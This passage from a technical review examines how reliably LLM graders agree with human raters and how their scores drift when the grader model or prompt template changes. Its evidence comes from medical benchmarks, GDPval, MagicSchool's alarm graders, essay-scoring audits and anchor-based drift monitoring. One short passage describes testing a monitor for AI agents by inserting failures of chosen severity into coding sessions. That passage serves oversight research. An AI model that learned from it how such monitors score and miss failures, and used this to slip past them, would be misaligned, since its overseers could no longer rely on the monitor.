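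The physicians themselves are no more consistent, disagreeing on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in the physicians' overall severity explain only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, so correcting for severity would do little. Disagreement was more common when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, problems that a benchmark's designers can partly fix.

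The larger problem is that the physicians' labels cover only 34 general criteria, while the full benchmark also contains criteria for individual conversations. In *MeditronFO*, the grader Gemma 4 31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698 on the physicians' labels, nearly the same as GPT-4.1. But when Gemma graded the open model gpt-oss-120b, the scores differed considerably from those OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

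| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1 as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| Hard conversations | 22.8 | 34.4 |
| General criteria only | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The answers weren't identical, because *MeditronFO* generated its own at the same low reasoning effort. That probably doesn't explain the first two rows, since OpenAI's scores for the same model at high effort (57.6 and 30.0) are still lower than Gemma's. Gemma is the stricter grader on the general criteria, which are the ones the physicians labelled. Two graders with almost the same agreement with physicians can thus differ by 6 points on those criteria and by more, in the opposite direction, on the rest, so no single adjustment would make their scores comparable.

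*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a successor to HealthBench, adapted 79 consultations to the Japanese health system, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers and treatment guidelines. The adapted criteria changed 17.7% of verdicts compared with a plain translation, while grading again with nothing changed altered 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar. Two physicians who judged the same responses had a kappa of only 0.51 before a review settled their differences, so the labels used to check the grader depend a good deal on that review.

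Other medical benchmarks have smaller checks. *LiveMedBench* used 50 cases and two physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a stricter design, with 159 responses and three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics and didn't see each other's judgements. It also states in advance that the grader is good enough if its macro F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the three reviewers, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Stating a rule is good practice, but the second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because fewer labels give a wider interval. All 159 responses also came from one model, so the check can't show whether agreement would be similar for other models.

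### GDPval

In GDPval's check, the grader gets full credit for making the same choice as an expert, half credit if only one of them declares a tie, and none if they choose opposite sides. A grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50% under this rule. One that always preferred the professional's work would score at least 52%, because even the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied only 47.6% of its comparisons. The grader's 66% and the experts' 71% are therefore closer than they seem to what an uninformed grader could score.

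Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa is less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa handles ordered scores. Their measure is the same as the observed agreement in linearly weighted kappa, so they would only have needed to add the correction for chance.

The 66% also excludes runs that ended in an error and 12 of the 220 public tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, for example because they required internet access. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead counts unreadable verdicts as wrong, which gives a lower but more realistic figure for a grader that has to score everything.

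GDPval's grader is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts when it assessed the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own responses. The average agreement of 66% is therefore least reliable for comparing OpenAI's best models with their competitors. OpenAI recommends expert comparison and does not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

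### What developers leave unpublished

Published agreement is likely to be higher than the agreement of graders in general, because developers decide which checks to publish. A team whose grader does badly will probably revise the template or choose another model and then report the better figure. Developers seldom report how many templates they tried before the final one. Huang and colleagues do say that they revised their rubrics repeatedly, but they don't report the agreement of the earlier versions.

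Later checks are even rarer. EUDAIMONIA uses its second sample to test the same rubrics on new responses, and the studies that compare graders mostly change the model and keep the prompt. None of the agreement figures in the opening table comes from comparing an old template with a new one on the same human labels. The figures are evidence of how well particular graders agreed with human raters at one point in time, so they cannot confirm or contradict the experiments in which researchers varied the template.

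### MagicSchool's 21 graders

A company that uses graders to raise alarms faces a different problem, because real failures may be so rare that nearly all alarms are false. MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and student chatbots. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe the 21 graders that check its products' responses. Each looks for one kind of failure, from mishandled signs of self-harm to shallow explanations, and passes or fails the response. Analysts then review the failures to decide whether a product needs changing. (A separate system moderates conversations in real time.)

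Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second LLM failed to confirm 94% of those flags. Because the second model could also be wrong, the team audited the graders on a fixed benchmark of 2,482 responses to invented but difficult requests. The 21 graders raised 4,002 flags on this benchmark, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%.

Together, the graders gave about 52,000 verdicts on the benchmark. A later audit found 43 real failures. If these were the only ones, the original verdicts were right 92% of the time but had a kappa of 0.01.

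The table shows the precision of a grader that catches 90% of real failures:

| Sound responses wrongly flagged | 1 failure in 10 | 1 failure in 100 | 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 56% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

MagicSchool's graders wrongly flagged almost 8% of sound responses, and about 1 verdict in 1,200 concerned a real failure. With failures that rare, analysts would get about eleven false alarms for every real one even if a grader wrongly flagged 1% of sound responses.

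The team now runs most graders up to five times on the same response, and the response fails only if every run fails it. The team also chose the model for each grader separately, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. It softened many of the rubrics so that a response fails only if the problem is unambiguous, affects most of the response, or shows in the response as a whole rather than in one item on a checklist. For example, the old sycophancy rubric failed any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so it failed warm but useful feedback. The new one requires at least five such phrases, and they must visibly crowd out the educational content.

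After these changes, the graders raised 88 flags on the same benchmark, and 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. In an early trial with three of the graders, requiring three failed runs instead of one reduced flags by only about 40%. The other 60% failed all three runs, so most of the flags were not random noise. The reading-level grader still runs only once, yet it went from flagging 11% of responses to none after a change of rubric and model.

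Precision varied widely between graders. Before the changes, the two graders for shallow reasoning and AI writing style produced 61% of all flags. After the changes, the two graders for malformed and cut-off responses produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. The other graders were right on 13 of their 58 flags, or 22%. All 20 flags from the grader for incomplete answers were wrong.

The comparison between 0.6% and 49% is also not quite fair, because the team dismissed many of the original 4,002 flags by fixed rules, while people reviewed all 88 of the later ones. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 even though the graders had become much more lenient overall. Wording added to nine rubrics to catch important failures may explain the increase, but the first audit may also have dismissed some real failures. This hardly affects the conclusion, because precision would have been only 1.1%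 even if all 43 had been among the original flags. More seriously, the team chose its rubrics, models and numbers of runs on the same benchmark, so precision on new responses could well be lower.

The number of ordinary failures that the softer graders miss is also unknown, because the team didn't label the responses that no grader flagged. Instead, it wrote 570 responses with obvious, severe failures, and the new graders caught all of them. Some graders were tested on as few as 12 of these, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. Obvious failures are also the easiest to catch. Apollo Research (2026) likewise inserts failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions to test a monitor for AI agents. It measures the average error of the monitor's severity scores, because a rule such as "review everything above 8" depends on the scores themselves and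 not just on their order. In both tests, the labels are based on the failures someone intended to create, which may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Graders can miss rare natural errors even when their ordinary ratings agree fairly well with a human's. For *MeditronFO*, a clinician checked 60 items of training data. Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with the clinician's quality ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.61, but it found only 3 of the 6 factual errors and 2 of the 4 unsafe recommendations. With six factual errors in the sample, the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Measuring it well would take a random sample of hundreds of items, or thousands if errors were as rare as MagicSchool's.

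MagicSchool's graders could also change when the team hadn't edited them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the grader's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate to learn that only the grader had changed and the products were as accurate as before.

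## Re-scoring the same answers after the grader has changed

MagicSchool's team had to investigate the fall in its pass rate because its graders scored new responses every day, so a change in the products could have caused it. Re-scoring stored answers rules out that cause, so any difference in scores comes from the graders or from random variation between repeated gradings.

Most studies of this kind replace the model and keep the template, so they are only indirect evidence about template edits. But several also changed a prompt's wording or content, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of changing the model and changing the prompt.

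Random variation between repeated requests can look like a change in the grader. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly sent the same model name identical requests to rank ten candidate solutions. Agreement between repeats was only about 0.80, whether they were sent on the same day or on different days. Many of the candidates were almost equally good, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a team that compared only rankings from different days could easily have blamed the disagreement on a new model version.

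Requesting a dated model version may not guarantee a fixed grader either. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May, and eight identical runs in June all showed an effect of exactly zero. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model. This is only one case, and a software fault could also explain the zeros.

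### Twelve LLMs as essay markers

*LLM Judges as Raters* is an audit with hypotheses and tests registered in advance. Twelve LLMs from four providers scored 2,377 essays that already had human scores. Of these, 977 were Portuguese essays in the format of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English school essays from ASAP, a public collection.

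On the Portuguese essays, the graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The graders' correlations with the human scores, which all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, don't reflect this 219-point spread. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but Sonnet 4.6's average score was almost 150 points lower.

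Trained human markers differ far less in severity than the LLM graders, whose standard deviation was about 8 to 15 times as large. The two markers of each set of English essays were about 1% of the score range apart on average, while the eleven graders were spread over 15% to 33% of it. This second comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two most extreme of eleven graders will usually be further apart than any two markers.

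### Reworded rubrics and whole-essay scores

The audit also tested whether rewording the rubric changed the order of the graders from most lenient to most severe. It measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of grader pairs in the same order under both wordings minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.89 for a paraphrased rubric in Portuguese and 0.56 for one in English. With eleven graders, which form 55 pairs, this means 3 pairs changed order in Portuguese and 12 in English. Only the Portuguese result met the audit's standard of 0.8.

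Tau compares the graders only with each other, so it would still be 1 if a paraphrase made every grader 50 points stricter. The Portuguese result therefore supports the claim that some models are stricter than others under either wording, but it doesn't show that a team could reword its rubric without changing the scores. In English, the spread between graders on one set of essays also shrank from 33% to 26% of the range.

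Asking for a different kind of score had a larger effect. The main Portuguese template asks for separate scores on five skills, which are added together, while an alternative template asks for a single score for the whole essay. On the same essays, switching to the single score moved graders' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. Some graders became stricter and others more lenient, so a team that switched between these templates would need a new correction for each grader it uses.

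A third edit kept the five skills but asked about each one in a separate request. A grader's general impression of an essay often influences all its sub-scores, which examiners call a halo effect. The audit measured this effect as the correlation between sub-scores that remains after allowing for the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. Separate requests lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. That makes the sub-scores more useful as feedback, but it doesn't show that the total moves closer to the human score. In the RAND experiments, splitting an essay rubric into sub-criteria increased the error for every grader.

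### Five version changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, all scored with the same template. A positive change in the table means the newer model was more lenient. The weighted kappa is the average over the five skills.

| Old and new model | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
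| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so a team can't assume that newer models are stricter.

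The registered hypothesis was that such drift would be "silent", meaning that severity would shift but weighted kappa would stay within 0.02 of its old value. The results refuted this. Kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs. In the fifth, the Llama pair, the average score fell by 71 points while kappa stayed almost the same, but the estimate was too imprecise to meet the standard for unchanged kappa.

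However, the refutation depends on the choice of statistic. Weighted kappa partly reflects how severe a grader is, but correlation doesn't. No correlation in the table changed by more than 0.03, and the correlation for Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly while its scores fell by 133 points. A team that tracked only correlation would have missed the drift in every case.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also compares neighbouring models on human-labelled data, mostly pairs of answers. It covers four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2, with the same main prompt throughout. After correction for multiple testing, only two of the 18 tests showed a reliable change in accuracy, and both were improvements from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On one difficult set of pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never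 differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

These accuracy figures appear much more stable than the essay results, partly because a choice between two answers has no pass mark. A grader that becomes equally strict about both answers still prefers the same one. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, as with the hypothetical templates A and B. The latest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, so the stable accuracy figures don't show that the graders were unaffected by how the template presents an item.

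### What marked essays can repair

The essay audit tested ways to correct each grader's scores using a small set of human-scored essays, then measured the typical error on 400 other essays. The simplest method adds the average difference between the human and grader scores to every new score. Another fits a straight line relating the two sets of scores, and a third matches their percentiles.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error (points) |
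|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matched percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit, but even the best method left an error of more than 150 points. Correcting for the average difference reduced squared error, which adds up across independent sources, by only about 30%. The rest comes from graders and humans disagreeing about particular essays, including errors in the human scores. Averaging more runs of a grader wouldn't help much, because most graders were already fairly consistent from run to run.

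The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. After a correction based on 100 essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10% but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so the grader still misclassified about one essay in four. According to the audit, such error rates mean that none of its graders is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

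A single correction also works only if a grader is equally severe on weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because an essay with a very high human score probably had a generous marker, and a second marker would tend to score it lower. Each English essay had two human markers, so the audit could run a better test by grouping the essays by the first marker's score and comparing the graders with the second. All eleven graders still favoured weaker essays on two of the four sets, but the pattern disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth. Because the pattern varies between sets, a team has to check for it on its own essays.

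The correction works much better for averages. If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and equally good essays the next year with Sonnet 4.6, the average would appear to fall by 133 points. In simulations, correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in either direction 95% of the time. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of human-scored essays, so with 10 per version it would be about 41 points.

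Detecting a version change takes fewer essays than correcting for it. When both versions re-scored the same 20 essays three times each, a paired test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. Unlike the paired test, an alarm based on weighted kappa needs human scores, and with 20 essays it detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time.

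The old version may become unavailable before a team can run the paired test. During the audit, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Storing the old grader's scores on a fixed set of essays avoids this problem.

### Three replacements of open models

In the essay audit, the models ran on a hosting platform that could change them without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used open models with fixed weights, so the researchers knew exactly which model produced each score. Its graders rated the soundness of machine-learning research proposals. The main results come from 220 proposals. A separate set of 48 anchors included 12 sound proposals and 12 with known flaws.

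The study ran each version twice on the pool to measure how much results varied between identical runs. The table reports rank agreement as Kendall's tau. The last column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed between versions, minus the share that changed when the same version ran again.

| Old and new model | Change in average score | Rank agreement between versions | Rank agreement of each version with itself | Extra changes in the top 30% |
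|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 and 0.68 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 35 points |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34 and 0.76 | 14 points |

The study uses its model of origin, order and resolution to diagnose a different change in each pair of graders. In the Qwen pair, the scores mainly shifted, though the ranking of the proposals also changed. In the Gemma pair, the main change was in the ranking, which changed much more than in the Qwen pair. The new Mistral lost most of its ability to distinguish the proposals, and 93% of its scores were the same value.

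Gemma's average score changed little because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. This looks like an improvement, since the new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. A team therefore has no reason to reject a new grader just because it disagrees with its predecessor, but it does need to stop comparing the new scores with the old ones.

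The new Mistral still wrote a different justification for each proposal, even though it nearly always gave the same score. It also listed slightly more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version hadn't done. So the problem seems to lie in turning an assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made little difference, but a paraphrase of the same rubric helped. These are the results on the 48 anchors at a temperature of 0.6:

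| Grader and rubric | Standard deviation of scores | Share of the most common score | Separation of sound and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1, original | 0.94 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Mistral 3.1, paraphrase | 0.87 | 60% | 1.17 |
| Mistral 3.2, original | 0.31 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Mistral 3.2, paraphrase | 0.53 | 65% | 0.92 |

Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, divided by the spread within each group. The study calls the paraphrase's effect a partial recovery, because the new version's scores remained much less spread out than the old version's. The recovery looks nearly complete when measured by separation, since the new version's 0.92 with the paraphrase is higher than the old version's 0.73 with the original rubric, but separation is a rough figure with only 12 proposals in each group. The study also says the paraphrase left the old version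 essentially unchanged, but the share of that version's scores at the most common value rose from 42% to 60%.

The collapse was also specific to the task. When the same two Mistral versions reviewed computer code, the new one was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but used the scale normally, with 31% of its scores on the most common value. The Qwen pair, which had clearly shifted on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code.

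### Facts added to the prompt

The researchers also tested whether newer graders score differently because of greater knowledge. The new Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one. If knowledge explained the difference in scores, giving both versions the same facts about each proposal should remove it.

Another LLM therefore extracted about six facts from each proposal, such as the method and the datasets, and the study added them to the prompt. As a control, it added general statements about the research area that were not specific to the proposal. The table shows the absolute gap between versions as a fraction of a standard deviation.

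| Prompt | Qwen, 80 proposals | Gemma, 48 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| With facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| With general statements | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The uninformative statements narrowed the gap more than the real facts did, though only the effect on Qwen was statistically clear. The study concludes that the format of the added material mattered rather than its content. So if scores change after a developer adds background information to a template, the grader may not be using that information. A simple check is to add irrelevant text of the same length and form.

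The extracted facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, because the researchers had deliberately excluded anything evaluative, so the experiment doesn't rule out that useful facts make a difference. The same added text can also affect two versions of a model very differently. When the researchers attached a list of defects from a different proposal, the scores of sound proposals fell by 0.95 points with the old Qwen but only 0.30 with the new one.

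### Where the two studies differ on rescaling

The essay audit recommends correcting each new version with a small human-scored sample, while *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that no general rescaling can undo the effects of some grader replacements. They disagree partly because their aims differ. The audit's correction removed a false change in the average score, but subtracting the average difference on a random sample will always do that, apart from sampling error. Its results for individual essays were much weaker, which fits the warning.

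The samples used for the correction also differed. The version study first fitted a straight line to 24 of its anchors. For Qwen, the line overcorrected, leaving a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74. But the old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they provided little information about the rest of the scale. A line fitted to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. The anchors therefore caused much of the failure for Qwen, but the correction still worked poorly for Gemma with a random sample.

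For individual proposals, a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the differences between versions by only 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. When the researchers ran both versions again, the differences for individual proposals had a correlation of just 0.25 with the first run for Qwen, so about three quarters of their variance was noise that no formula could remove. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81. The researchers present the small reductions as a limit of rescaling for both pairs, but the evidence that versions truly disagree about particular proposals is strong for Gemma and weak for Qwen.

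Rescaling also can't help when a new version finds different faults. When a proposal's score moved by at least a point, the researchers had another LLM compare the two versions' written reasons. It judged that they had made the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these judgements against human ones.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested this more directly on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On a sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% on the accept side of the scale and Opus 5.5 rated 12% there, compared with 31% of human reviews. Guo then removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' written critiques and had each version rate both sets. Across 79 papers, replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by 35 percentage points, averaged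 over the two versions as raters. A third model rating the same critiques produced the same drop, so much of the change comes from what Opus 5.5 writes about a paper rather than from stricter final ratings.

Even so, the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly. Their rankings of 57 further papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeat runs of the same version. A conference that used the scores to select a fixed number of papers would see far less change than one with a fixed pass mark.

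### A check of about 200 calls

Since replacements can fail in different ways, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a test to run before adopting a new grader. The old and new versions each score the same anchors several times, which takes about 200 model calls in total. The team then asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new grader still distinguish answers? | More than half of its scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
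| Has the ranking changed? | The versions agree less with each other than each does with itself | Re-score everything with the new grader, or keep the old one |
| Has only the severity changed? | More than 10% of answers move across the pass mark | Correct the scores using the anchors |

The order matters because a correction would hide the first two problems. An average can look right after correction even if the grader gives every answer the same score.

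About 24 anchors were enough for a stable diagnosis of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, provided that the set included both sound and flawed proposals. For the new Mistral, separation alone would have missed the collapse in about half of the resampled anchor sets, but the collapse was obvious from the share of identical scores.

The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the test indicated that a correction was needed. On the full pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark. A correction based on the anchors reduced this to 19%. In the DeepSeek pair, the larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one, and the test again indicated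 that a correction was needed.

These tests covered only the first and third questions. The second would also have raised a warning for the GPT pair, because the two versions' rank agreement on the anchors was 0.85, while each version's agreement with itself was about 0.9. Following the table literally would then mean re-scoring rather than correcting. That would probably have been better, since 19% of proposals were still on the wrong side of the mark after the correction. But the rule for rankings may be too strict to be useful, since every pair with repeat runs triggered it, including Qwen. A team could instead limit how many selected answers may change beyond what repeat noise would cause.

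The anchors considerably understated the GPT shift. The 12.5% also represents only 6 of 48 proposals, too few to tell whether the true figure is above 10%. The study's advice for a result that close to a threshold is to score a larger sample. Teams also need to repeat the check for each kind of task, because the same models behaved so differently on proposals and code.

### Editing the template while the answers stay fixed

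The same procedure works for a template edit, with the old and new templates in place of the two models. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, 2026), ChatGPT scored eight stored Gemini outputs with three successive versions of the grading prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0.0 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. ChatGPT also judged that none of the outputs had the required three sections when it used the first version, but that all of them did when it used either of the other two.

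Eight outputs and one grader are too few to estimate how large such effects usually are, and without human marks we can't tell which prompt was best. But the number of sections in a text is a matter of fact, so the grader must have misapplied the rule about sections to all eight outputs, either under the first version of the prompt or under both later ones. A simple program could have counted the sections.

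The same edit casts doubt on another result in the paper. Under the baseline grading prompt, 8 of 48 outputs broke the format when their instructions stated it, and 34 of 48 did when the instructions only implied it. The eight re-scored outputs apparently belong to those 34, so a later grading prompt would have reduced the 34 to 26 even if no other scores changed. Zhu advises teams to record the grader's prompt version, never to combine scores from different versions, and to try an edit on a small sample first, with a rule for when to undo it.

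Changed criteria can reorder models even when the grader is ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-scored 800 stored runs of AI agents after a benchmark revised its criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. The new criteria changed 77 verdicts, some in each direction. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. On another set of tasks, the new software misread the format of four old files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without giving a warning. A team that re-scores old answers therefore has to check that the new software reads them correctly before interpreting the difference.

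Guo compared prompt changes and version changes on the same papers. The original prompt told the models that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Guo removed that sentence, replaced it with an acceptance rate of 30%, and separately replaced the long system prompt of the software that ran the Claude models with a single line.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6: accept share | Opus 5.5: accept share |
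|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% |
| No sentence about acceptance | 95% | 21% |
| Acceptance rate of 30% stated | 92% | 12% |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

No prompt change moved either version by more than 25 points, while the two versions differed by at least 43 points under every prompt on the papers both had rated. This doesn't show that versions generally matter more than templates, because these two Opus versions are seven months and several releases apart, and the prompt edits didn't change the review form or its rating scale. In the essay audit, asking for one overall score moved some graders by about as much as the largest version change did. Re-scoring with the same model under a stricter prompt, as Li did, is a better test of how much an edit can change severity.

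Version studies are more useful for showing which statistics can miss a change, and how many stored answers are needed to detect one, than for predicting the size of a template effect. They also show that a template edit needs to be tested on each model. The one-line system prompt left all of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged but lowered Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points, so a developer who tested it only on the newer version would have thought it harmless.

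## Tests of methods for keeping a grader calibrated

The same template edit can affect graders differently, so a team has to test its own grader. Researchers have tried methods for testing a grader before use, monitoring it during use, and repairing it after its agreement with human raters has fallen. Each method covers only some of the ways a grader can go wrong.

### Stress tests before use

Dev and colleagues at RAND released the Judge Reliability Harness as open-source software in February 2026. It keeps the grader's template fixed and changes the answers the grader marks. A language model rewrites each answer in several ways, and a person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the grader.

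Most of the rewrites should leave the score unchanged. They add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. Another kind changes the answer so that it deserves the opposite verdict. The software also submits unchanged answers repeatedly, and when the grader scores on a scale, it generates answers meant to deserve each score.

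Dev and colleagues ran four graders (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on ten answers from each of three benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench mostly require a yes-or-no verdict on safety, and Persuade requires a score from 1 to 6 for a student essay. The table shows how often the expected score was given, averaged over all four graders.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
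|---|---|---|---|
| None (same answer repeated) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| New layout (average of three kinds) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. With the repeated answers as the baseline, this holds only for HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered reliability by 26 points and new layouts lowered it by 5. On Persuade, graders gave the expected score more often after either change than on the unchanged essays, so the low reliability there mostly reflects ordinary disagreement with the reference scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for the unchanged essays correlated at 0.94 with the expected scores but differed from them by 0.9 points on average, which suggests a difference in severity.

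With ten answers per test, a single grader's figure has a margin of error of about 30 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The most worrying figure is the 50% for reversed verdicts on FORTRESS, because a safety grader has to detect when a response becomes harmful. But GPT-4o mini wrote those responses, and its safety training may have kept it from making them harmful enough. In a separate test on records of AI agents, GPT-4o was supposed to insert violations into 16 records, but people had to correct 14 of them, mainly because of the model's safety guardrails.

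A team could also save the rewritten answers and grade them with both its old and new templates. This might show whether an edit made the grader more sensitive to length or layout, without new human labels. This is an inference, because Dev and colleagues compared models, not templates.

### Agreement over several templates

An agreement figure for one template may depend on a lucky wording. A stricter test is to have several people write templates independently, run them all on the same labelled answers, and report the average agreement and its spread. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's experiment, GPT-4o's agreement on yes-or-no relevance judgments varied far more across prompts written by people than across prompts written by LLMs, so using only LLM-written templates would have hidden most of the variation.

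Some of the spread in agreement between templates is due to chance. If five templates are equally good and any two of them give different grades on 12% of answers, their agreement with 200 human labels would typically span 4 points, for example from 83% to 87%.

The average describes how well a model grades with a typical template, which is useful for comparing models or judging a published claim, but a team that uses only one template still has to check that template.

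### Anchors during use

Tests before use can't catch later changes. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li uses an anchor set to tell whether a fall in scores comes from the product or from the grader. The team already has an alarm for falling product scores, and the anchors provide a second one:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchors (200 in the main experiments). The grader scores them all once, which establishes the normal gap between its scores and the human labels.
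2. After every fifth product answer, the software picks an anchor at random and the current grader scores it again.
3. The software compares the new gap with the normal one and adds the result to its running evidence that the grader has changed.

The evidence takes the form of a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the grader has become stricter. With the grader's score $y$ and the human label $h$ both on a scale from 0 to 1, each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

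$$1+\lambda\,(q_0-g), \qquad g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the average of $g$ at the start, and $\lambda$ is the stake, which the software sets using only earlier anchors. A second gambler, whose factor has the sign reversed, bets that the grader has become more lenient. If the grader hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so neither gambler can expect to gain. The probability that a gambler's wealth ever reaches a level $B$ is then at most $1/B$.

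A grader that scores $R$ criteria needs $2R$ gamblers. If the team sounds the alarm when any gambler reaches $2R/\alpha$, the total probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the team checks. For a single criterion and $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm level is 20.

Suppose the science grader used to match the teachers on average but has become stricter. With the largest allowed stake ($\lambda = 2$), the factor simplifies to $1 + (h-y)$. One point on the five-point scale is a quarter of the range, so each point of extra strictness adds 0.25 to the factor.

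| Anchor | Teachers' score | Grader's score | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
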